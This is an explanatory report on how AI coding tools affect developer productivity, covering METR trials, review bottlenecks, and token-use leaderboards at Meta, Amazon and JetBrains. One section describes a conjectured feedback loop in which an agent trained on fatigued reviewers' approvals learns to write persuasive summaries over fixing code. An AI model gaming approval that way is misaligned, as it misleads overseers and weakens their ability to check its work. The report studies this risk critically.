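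Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran this trial at METR with 16 developers. The developers had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects typically had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could choose to work without AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

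Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. On the same scale, the developers predicted 76 minutes before the trial and estimated 80 afterwards. Outside experts were even further off, with those in economics predicting 61 minutes and those in machine learning 62.

The developers' predictions correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, at about 0.6 in both conditions, but they misjudged the difference AI made. They could see how long a task had taken but not how long it would have taken in the other condition.

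The researchers measured time on tasks that developers had defined before the coin flip, so nobody could improve the result by splitting work up or writing longer code. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, so a manager who counted lines would have seen a large gain.

### Where the 119 minutes went

Total time shows that a task was slow but not why. The researchers therefore labelled 143 hours of screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds and, after removing unreliable recordings, analysed 84 hours from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for and reviewing output and, to some extent, doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

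Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Suppose a piece of code takes ten minutes to write by hand, while prompting the AI, waiting and reading the result takes five. If the developer can use the result 44% of the time and otherwise writes the code by hand, the average is 5 + 0.56 × 10 = 10.6 minutes, which is slower than working without the AI. She may still remember the five minutes she saved on each success.

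Becker and colleagues also found evidence that the projects' large size and the developers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown. They call their evidence on causes speculative and warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. That August, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

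METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate AI's benefit. More developers now declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

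Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is 27.5%. If she keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving can be only 5%. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how much time they had spent on any one task.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much the missing work matters. It starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% by giving the missing tasks and developers values deliberately chosen to favour AI. The 20% figure shows how far selection could shift the result and is not a best guess.

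Records of the work don't solve the problem either. In another experiment, METR used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken by hand. Compared with the time people actually spent, these estimates gave time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, which the researcher calls a soft upper bound. One likely reason is that people give agents tasks they would never have done by hand, so nobody would have worked some of the hours counted as saved.

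METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much faster, and self-reports are a poor substitute. In METR's May 2026 survey, its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged such gains before.

### A mandate to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. Productivity meant the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code.

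He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes months when engineers were inactive, rose by a factor of 2.31.

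The increase at the date of the announcement was small. To estimate the effect of AI itself, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI users were producing 1.46 times as many pull requests by April 2026. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and one was not statistically significant.

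He and colleagues found no sign that engineers were splitting their work into more pull requests, which is an obvious way to cheat on a public target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than the total, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But longer pull requests are weak evidence of more useful work, since AI can write more lines for the same job. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure what the added code accomplished.

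The code also cost more to produce. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. Claude Code spending per pull request rose from roughly $1.60 to $19. These figures exclude Cursor and everyone's working time. Since $856 a month is small next to a developer's salary, the hours colleagues spent on review may well have cost more.

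### Reviewers who could not keep up

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company increasingly relied on automated review:

| Type of review | Earlier share of pull requests | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
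| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests more than tripled. For every 1,000 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 3,100 in the later one, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 110 to about 990. Reviews with a written comment rose from about 390 to 650, so people commented more in total, but code was arriving much faster than they could comment on it.

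The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong. But each merged change counted the same toward the company's target, whether a colleague had studied it, just clicked "approve" or never seen it.

Tracking how long pull requests took to merge would have revealed the problem at first but later hidden it. At the peak in 2025, one in ten merged pull requests took longer than about 66 hours from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merging. That threshold fell in 2026 because more code was merged without comments from a human reviewer. For pull requests that did get comments, it had peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73, compared with 63 before the surge.

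### What flat merge and revert rates can show

Despite the thinner review, the company's usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, but neither number is a good measure of slower damage.

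The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are. If they approve more readily, or software approves for them, faulty changes merge too, and the rate stays high.

A revert is better evidence because it happens after the code is in use. But somebody first has to notice the fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times, more than any other type, but the researchers had no issue-tracker data to show whether these repaired old faults or new ones. Bug fixes followed AI-authored changes within a week more often than they followed other changes, by 5.3 percentage points. New features also followed AI-authored changes more often, by nearly as much, so the difference may only reflect busy periods.

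Rapid growth in the number of changes can also keep the revert rate flat while quality falls. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2% of them three months later, so each month's 20 reverts equal 2% of that month's merges. Then the share of faulty changes doubles to 4%, and over the next three months the volume doubles to 2,000 a month. The resulting 40 reverts are still 2% of that month's merges. Most reverts probably come sooner than three months, which would make the effect smaller. A design fault that makes every later change harder may never lead to a revert.

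### Seventeen times the code and 1.3 times the releases

The company's records end at the merge, but *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, follows the work further. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because developers in the same period who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

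The estimates below combine the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that people can install, rose by only 30%. A company could therefore report a much larger or smaller productivity gain by choosing which stage to measure.

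Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further work, such as review. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the work at this stage stays fixed, this stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in what it receives. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra input can replace human effort. The estimates fit a σ of 0.25, so ρ is −3. Suppose θ is 0.5. Doubling the code then raises the next stage's output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, and more code than that adds almost nothing. If the company doubles its review effort along with the code, output doubles.

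The model fits the pattern, but that doesn't prove that review is the bottleneck. AI also makes it easy to start projects that nobody means to release. The company's review records are more direct evidence, though they come from a single firm.

More software also didn't lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly on Google Play and little on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise on any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The new applications may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

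### One change from prompt to release

A team can find its bottleneck by following a single change and measuring how long it waits at each stage. Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a feature that lets customers choose the currency on their invoices.

| Stage | What happens | Measure that would reveal a queue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent writes the code | Time from the prompt to a usable version, including failed attempts |
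| Author's check | The developer reads and tests it | Number and age of finished agent runs she hasn't opened |
| Pickup | The pull request waits for a colleague | Time from opening to the first human review |
| Review | The colleague asks for changes or approves | Time from first human review to merging, separated by depth of review |
| Release | The merged code waits for the next version | Number and age of merged changes not yet released |
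| Use | Customers can choose a currency | Time until the first customers use it, and the share who ever do |

Suppose the team opens 30 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 25, so the queue grows by five a week. After eight weeks, 40 are waiting, and a new one will wait more than a week and a half. Even if the agent has cut the writing time from six hours to two, the customer gets the currency option later than before. The weekly count of merged changes stays at 25, so it doesn't show the growing delay. As *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* points out, if developers write code 30% faster and the time from request to release doesn't change, writing was not the bottleneck.

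An automated reviewer may respond within seconds, so counting its response as the first review would hide the wait for a human reviewer. He and colleagues counted only human reviews. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 3% less time to open after the first commit than the same author's other pull requests of similar size in the same month. They then waited about 15% longer for a first human review and took another 20% longer to merge.

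He and his colleagues advise companies to set targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. Their study counts any review with a human-written comment as substantive. A target for thoroughness would need a better definition, because a hurried reviewer could satisfy that one by typing "looks fine".

### When tired approvals become training data

Cursory review may also affect the AI itself if its developer treats approvals as evidence of good work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a possible feedback loop. An agent asks a person to approve so many actions that the person tires and stops reading closely. The developer then uses those approvals to train or evaluate the agent. Training comes to favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make later approvals even less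 careful.

Suppose an alert reviewer approves 20% of faulty changes, 30% of faulty changes with a confident summary and 95% of sound changes. A tired reviewer approves 75%, 92% and 90%, respectively. With the alert reviewer, fixing the fault raises the chance of approval by 75 percentage points, and making the summary confident raises it by 10. With the tired reviewer, the increases are 15 and 17 points. If approval is the reward, training on the tired reviewer's decisions therefore rewards the agent slightly more for improving the summary than for fixing the code.

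Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence for several parts of this loop. Research on automation has long found that people who mostly watch a system lose track of what it is doing and become worse at stepping in. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents often rely on the agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. People also tend to prefer and trust AI models that agree with them too readily, and companies commonly train language models on human feedback.

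The complete loop is a conjecture, which they call "potential" in their position paper. They report no experiment in which reviewers grew tired, a developer trained the agent on their approvals, and the agent's summaries then became more persuasive or its work worse. Some of the evidence for lasting damage to people's judgement is indirect, such as an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The company with the output mandate illustrates only the beginning of the loop. Silent approvals rose there, but He and colleagues did not measure fatigue, and nothing in their study indicates that anyone trained a model on the approvals.

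The conjecture is still plausible enough to justify checking approvals before training on them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time per decision while approving just as often, or planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If a company's reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted errors in January and 6 of 20 in June, it would have good reason to leave June's approvals out of training. The researchers warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that Goodhart's law applies to them too. If the company used the catch rate in appraisals, reviewers would have an incentive to learn what planted errors look like.

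## Ranking employees by how much AI they use

A company that can't tell whether AI is improving its software can still measure how much AI its employees use. Providers bill by the token, so companies already have the figures, and by early 2026 several large technology companies had rankings of employees by tokens used. Using as many tokens as possible to look productive soon became known as tokenmaxxing.

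A token count is a process metric because it measures a resource that goes into the work. It may be the easiest process metric to collect, since nobody has to look at the work.

### Leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's Claude models. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it tracked more than 85,000 staff, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, the top user's tokens would cost $1.4 million, but the actual cost was probably lower because providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

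The ranking was unofficial, but Meta had given its staff reasons to care about it. It had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and it reportedly also had an official token dashboard for engineers. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive, and that this should continue with "no limit."

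The leaderboard went offline two days after the news site The Information reported on it in April. The closing notice cited the sharing of data outside the company and did not mention gaming. Meta said the employee had made the decision and the company had not asked for it. In a memo that month, Bosworth told staff that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it, according to The State of AI's *Meta caps employee AI usage*, and in June Meta moved to limit how much AI employees used. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* reports that by September Meta no longer considered token counts and AI adoption dashboards in engineers' evaluations. New review guidance reportedly allows results achieved with AI "or other means". Meta still encouraged staff to try Hatch, an unreleased agent that uses more tokens than an ordinary chatbot.

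Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, was also created by a group of employees, who according to the company wanted to show colleagues how AI could speed up their work. But Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. In May, the Financial Times reported that employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told staff that the numbers would not affect their performance reviews, but *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that several of them worried managers were watching anyway.

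Amazon closed KiroRank at the end of May. A senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to use AI for the sake of using it. A spokesperson denied that the ranking had ever been meant to encourage this, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). Amazon now looks at "normalised deployments", which heise online describes as a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code and the Miami Herald describes as code that ships. These descriptions don't match, since a developer who uses AI every day on code that never ships would do well by the first and badly by the second.

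In a memo to its engineers published on 27 October, Amazon calls token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" when detached from results. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that the company prefers to measure long-term outcomes. Marc Brooker, an Amazon vice president, has said the company looks at product launches and successful changes to running software. But Amazon also says in the memo that it is appropriate to use the metrics "with care and judgement". Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) remarks that Amazon explains why it will keep using the metric two paragraphs after declaring it broken.

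The two positions are compatible if managers use the numbers only to decide where to look. For example, the memo suggests examining both the teams that use AI most and those that use it least, to find out whether AI improves delivery. But employees who already doubted the promise about performance reviews have little reason to believe that managers will use the numbers only for this purpose.

### How much gaming there was

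The reports that employees inflated their numbers are anecdotal. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) bases the claim on what employees said about their colleagues. Munis writes that some Meta employees kept agents working for hours to raise their counts, but gives no source or number. Many later articles repeat these accounts and so aren't independent evidence.

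Amazon's response is somewhat better evidence that employees there gamed the ranking. Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that the company closed the ranking after finding that they were doing so. But none of these accounts gives the number of people involved or the share of tokens they wasted.

An employer may find it hard to get those figures. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI providers don't share the content of sessions by default, and few companies record it themselves. The employer usually sees how many tokens someone used but not what they were used for.

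People can also run up a high token count without cheating. An agent typically sends the model the whole conversation so far on every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the agent sends 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second and 40,000 on the fortieth, for a total of 820,000. If the employee starts a fresh conversation every ten turns, the total for the same forty turns is only 220,000, plus any background she has to repeat. An employee who never starts a fresh conversation could rise up the leaderboard through that habit alone.

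### Tokens and commits at JetBrains

Agarwal and colleagues studied engineers at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers and employs some of the researchers. The engineers had no spending target and could choose how much to use coding agents. The researchers compared 404 engineers' token use with their commits in each of five weeks in the summer of 2026.

Engineers' weeks were sorted into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, a heavy week (90th percentile of token use) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as a light one (10th percentile). Two engineers with similar numbers of commits could therefore be at opposite ends of a leaderboard that ranks token use. Much of this spread comes from people who hardly use agents. Across all weeks with any agent use, a heavy week used about five times the median number of tokens, and a light one about a twentieth.

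The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits, with a confidence interval from 2% to 25%. That is less than one extra commit in the median active week, which had eight. In a week when an engineer made twice as many commits as usual, they used about 20% more tokens. If token use rose in proportion to output, both figures would be 100%.

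Comparing engineers with each other gave a similar result. Those who used twice as many tokens made about 8% more commits. Over the five weeks, an engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. If the 8% applied to every doubling in between, the heavier user would have made only about 60% more commits.

The relationship between tokens and commits may look weak partly because commits are a noisy measure of work. When the researchers used lines of code to correct for some of this noise, token use was about 40% higher in weeks with twice the usual output, instead of 20%. Delays between using an agent and committing the result don't explain much of the weakness, since tokens and commits were most closely related on the same day.

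Four work metrics (commits, lines changed, bug-related commits and days with a commit) explained 38% of the variation in token use between engineers, but only 13% of the variation between one engineer's weeks. Both figures come from predicting token use in held-out data. Job role and team predicted token use no better than a simple weekly average. The engineer's identity alone accounted for 79% of the variation in the sample, so the token count largely reflects a personal habit of working through agents.

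A leaderboard at JetBrains would therefore be a poor measure of output even if everyone were honest. Closing a leaderboard stops people from gaming it, but the count of AI use is still a weak proxy.

### Why the 10% is not the effect of spending more

A manager can't predict from the 10% what would happen if she doubled somebody's token use. Engineers chose how much to use agents, and whatever influenced that choice may have influenced their commits too. Before a deadline, an engineer may work longer hours, which raises both tokens and commits and makes tokens look more productive than they are. While chasing an obscure bug, she may run an agent for days and then commit a single line, which makes tokens look less productive than they are.

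Comparing an engineer with herself removes stable differences between engineers, such as skill. The researchers also allowed for events that affected everyone, such as a new model that made up 45% of all token use within two weeks of its arrival. They couldn't account for whatever made a particular week unusual for one person.

A target would also change what people do with the extra tokens. An engineer who doubles her use because she has more work for an agent may get more done, but if she does it to avoid last place, she may only produce more tokens, which would be a causal Goodhart failure. Even if the association at JetBrains were entirely causal and still held after token use became a target, doubling token use would increase commits by only about 10%.

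Another 178 engineers who worked on the same products had no recorded agent use. In the seven weeks before the token data begin, they made a median of 65 commits, compared with 52 for those who later used agents. The gap could be due to chance, and the 178 may have used chatbots that the company's records don't cover. Even so, the gap makes it hard to assume that someone at the bottom of a token ranking is falling behind.

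### Work that never becomes a commit

Commits are also a proxy. A commit count doesn't show whether the code is good or needed, and an engineer can raise the count by splitting one change into five. Reviewing a colleague's code, working out a design or rejecting a bad idea may produce no commits. A weak relationship between tokens and commits could therefore mean that people wasted the tokens, or that they used them for valuable work that commits don't record.

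Weeks without a commit accounted for only 4% of all tokens, but tokens also go to other work in weeks with commits. The researchers estimate from how token use varied with output that up to about two fifths of all tokens were not tied to commits. This is an upper bound because it includes the fixed number of tokens needed to use an agent at all.

An anonymous survey at JetBrains suggests that these tokens went to both useful work and waste. In 89% of their assessments of the coding agents, technical staff reported at least one recent use besides coding, such as analysing data, researching a topic or planning. One respondent had fixed a bug in a system without already knowing its code. But when respondents were asked how they had lost time, 49% of the substantive answers described wrong or poor output.

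Some analytics companies divide the token bill by the number of merged pull requests and call the result a return on investment. Such ratios can change even if an engineer uses the agent in the same way. A JetBrains engineer who makes twice her usual commits uses about 1.2 times her usual tokens, so her tokens per commit fall by 40% and she looks more efficient. An engineer who writes half her code by hand also looks efficient, because the ratio includes the commits she wrote without the agent. So the company with the output mandate can't conclude from the rising cost per pull request alone that its extra spending was wasted.

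Companies now trying to save money face the same difficulty. According to Infobae, Microsoft has given each division a token budget since July and made a cheaper model the default. A per-person limit would mostly affect the heaviest users. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users consumed 79% of all tokens, but a larger share of their use was connected to commits than that of lighter users. A limit would therefore reduce useful work along with waste, and the token count doesn't show how much of each. Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying to make each call cheaper first, for example by shortening the text that agents send repeatedly.

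### A simulation with instructed employees

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) simulated what happens when employees keep asking an AI agent for more work. One language model played the employee and another did the work. "Token-max" instructions encouraged the simulated employee to prolong the interaction, and "outcome-max" instructions told it to get a correct result at little cost. After each response, it either accepted the work or asked for another step. The researchers then checked the result with tests that neither model could see.

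On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, the two sets of instructions gave these results:

| | Token-max | Outcome-max |
|---|---|---|
| Success on all tasks | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Easy tasks | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Medium tasks | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Hard tasks | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Average tokens per task | 21,100 | 9,400 |

Overall success was almost the same under the outcome-max instructions as under the token-max ones, with fewer than half the tokens. The outcome-max instructions produced about 51 correct repairs per million tokens, compared with 23 for token-max. But they led to much less success on hard tasks, which gains on easier ones nearly offset.

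Two tasks that Xu and colleagues examined in detail show where the extra tokens went. The agent's first patch (its proposed code change) was correct under both sets of instructions on one task and faulty under both on the other.

| First patch | Instructions | What the simulated employee did next | Total tokens | Final patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Token-max | Asked for more tests, edge cases and documentation | 33,602 | Correct |
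| Correct | Outcome-max | Accepted it | 7,696 | Correct |
| Faulty | Token-max | Asked whether existing code would still work | 30,901 | Correct |
| Faulty | Outcome-max | Said it looked good | 4,456 | Faulty |

A token leaderboard would give the two token-max runs nearly the same score, even though one used about 26,000 extra tokens without making the patch any more correct and the other found a real defect. Ranking people by how few tokens they use would be no better, because the run that used the fewest tokens is the only one that failed. A token count measures how much checking was done, but someone has to read the questions or test the patches, as the researchers did, to learn whether the checking was any good.

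Xu and colleagues propose rewarding verified results per unit of cost, which is a better target than tokens but can make people stop too soon. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of fixing a bug for $1, and another dollar would raise the chance to 60%. The second dollar lowers the expected number of fixes per dollar from 0.5 to 0.3, so an employee judged on that ratio would score better by stopping. But if a fix is worth $200, the second dollar adds $20 of expected value. In the simulation, the average saving of 11,700 tokens would be worth about six cents at $5 per million. That is far less than the value of fixing a serious bug, although the saving on hard tasks may have been larger and a real employee's time would count too.

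The researchers prescribed the behaviour in the simulation and measured its consequences, so the simulation can't show that a leaderboard makes people behave that way. When they stated only the objective, without rules on when to continue, the average success rate didn't change and the gain in efficiency was too small to distinguish from chance.

In another experiment, simulated firms of twelve employees replaced their three lowest-ranked employees after each of five periods. The firm that ranked employees by tokens made an average loss of about $13,200, while the one that ranked them by verified results per unit of cost made a profit of about $2,600. These amounts depend on assumed wages and task values, but the experiment illustrates a second way a ranking can do damage. If it influences who keeps their job, wasteful habits can spread through a company even when no employee changes how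 she works.

### The argument for counting use anyway

Supporters of usage rankings often admit that the measure is crude, but argue that people rarely change how they work without a push. Gil Luria, a financial analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thinks most people won't try something new without an incentive, though he also called the reported behaviour at Amazon unhealthy. Infobae cites two executives who defended the practice in the *Wall Street Journal*. Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia Capital described rankings as a way to turn adoption into a game. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, accepted that employees could manipulate the numbers and that some of the use was worthless, but considered heavy use essential to her company's survival.

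This is a reasonable argument for a short campaign. A developer who has never tried an agent can't know whether one would help her, and if the aim is just to get people to try one, measuring activity comes close to measuring the goal. But then the company should count users rather than tokens, as Amazon's 80% target did. A developer could meet that target with one question a week, so it gave her little reason to waste tokens, but also little reason to learn much.

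How a company defines "using AI" greatly affects how much adoption it measures. When the software engineer Steve Yegge called Google's adoption of AI shallow, Google replied that 40,000 of its people used agents every week. Yegge responded with a threshold of four million tokens a day. Both could be right, since a few heavy users account for most tokens. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of engineers who use agents on most working days, which doesn't rise merely because conversations get longer.

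Some executives go further and treat high spending as a sign of a good engineer. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that produce those tokens. Bosworth's example of the engineer who spent his salary on tokens is a single case, and Bosworth chose it because the engineer was his best. Someone that good might also be quick to adopt new tools, without the tools accounting for most of his higher productivity.

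Conaway (2026) replies to these arguments in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, a research programme that studies what makes software teams successful. DORA's research found that about 30% of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all, and Conaway accepts that a team can't benefit from tools its members refuse to try. A ranking might also identify skilled users who could teach their colleagues.

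But Conaway thinks the disadvantages outweigh these benefits. Token counts are easy to inflate, and teams with the largest budgets often deliver only slightly more at ten times the cost. Developers under pressure may accept poor code without careful review or worry about losing their jobs. Some reportedly keep their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues, which would make it less useful to identify them as people to learn from. The JetBrains data support the point about low returns. Conaway's evidence for the damage to morale and cooperation comes mainly from press reports and podcasts. Those effects are plausible, but nobody has measured how common they are.

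DORA advises judging AI by a team's existing measures of software delivery, along with the cost per accepted change and the amount of code that needs rework. Conaway considers individual token scores harmful and suggests measuring tokens by team, application or use case instead. Shopify replaced its leaderboard with a usage dashboard to reduce competition. It also added automatic checks that catch runaway agents and flag unusual daily spending, a use of token data that doesn't assume tokens measure productivity.

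Ranking teams instead of individuals may make people less competitive, but it doesn't make the token count more informative. Agarwal and colleagues found that tokens and commits were no more closely related when totaled by team than they were for individuals. Cost per accepted change has much the same weakness as tokens per commit, since a team can lower it by dividing its work into smaller changes.

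Token counts are more useful for finding people to talk to than for ranking them. At JetBrains, the heaviest users were largely the same throughout the five weeks, so a manager could identify them reliably, but she couldn't tell from the count whether they were skilled. In weeks when engineers used more tokens than their output would predict, more of their calls came from sessions longer than two hours, in which the agent repeatedly resends the accumulated text. Some of those engineers may have been working on difficult problems, and others may just have needed to start a new conversation. The manager would have to watch them work to find out, and it would be worth also watching a productive colleague who uses few tokens.

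Such a colleague may have a good reason for using few tokens. Amazon's memo says that if current AI tools don't help with someone's work, that is "a finding, not a failing", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. If an engineer explains that her agent can't run the hardware tests, so she needs half a day to check each of its suggestions, the company learns what to fix. But if her appraisal depended on her token count, she would be better off hiding the problem and running the agent on pointless tasks.
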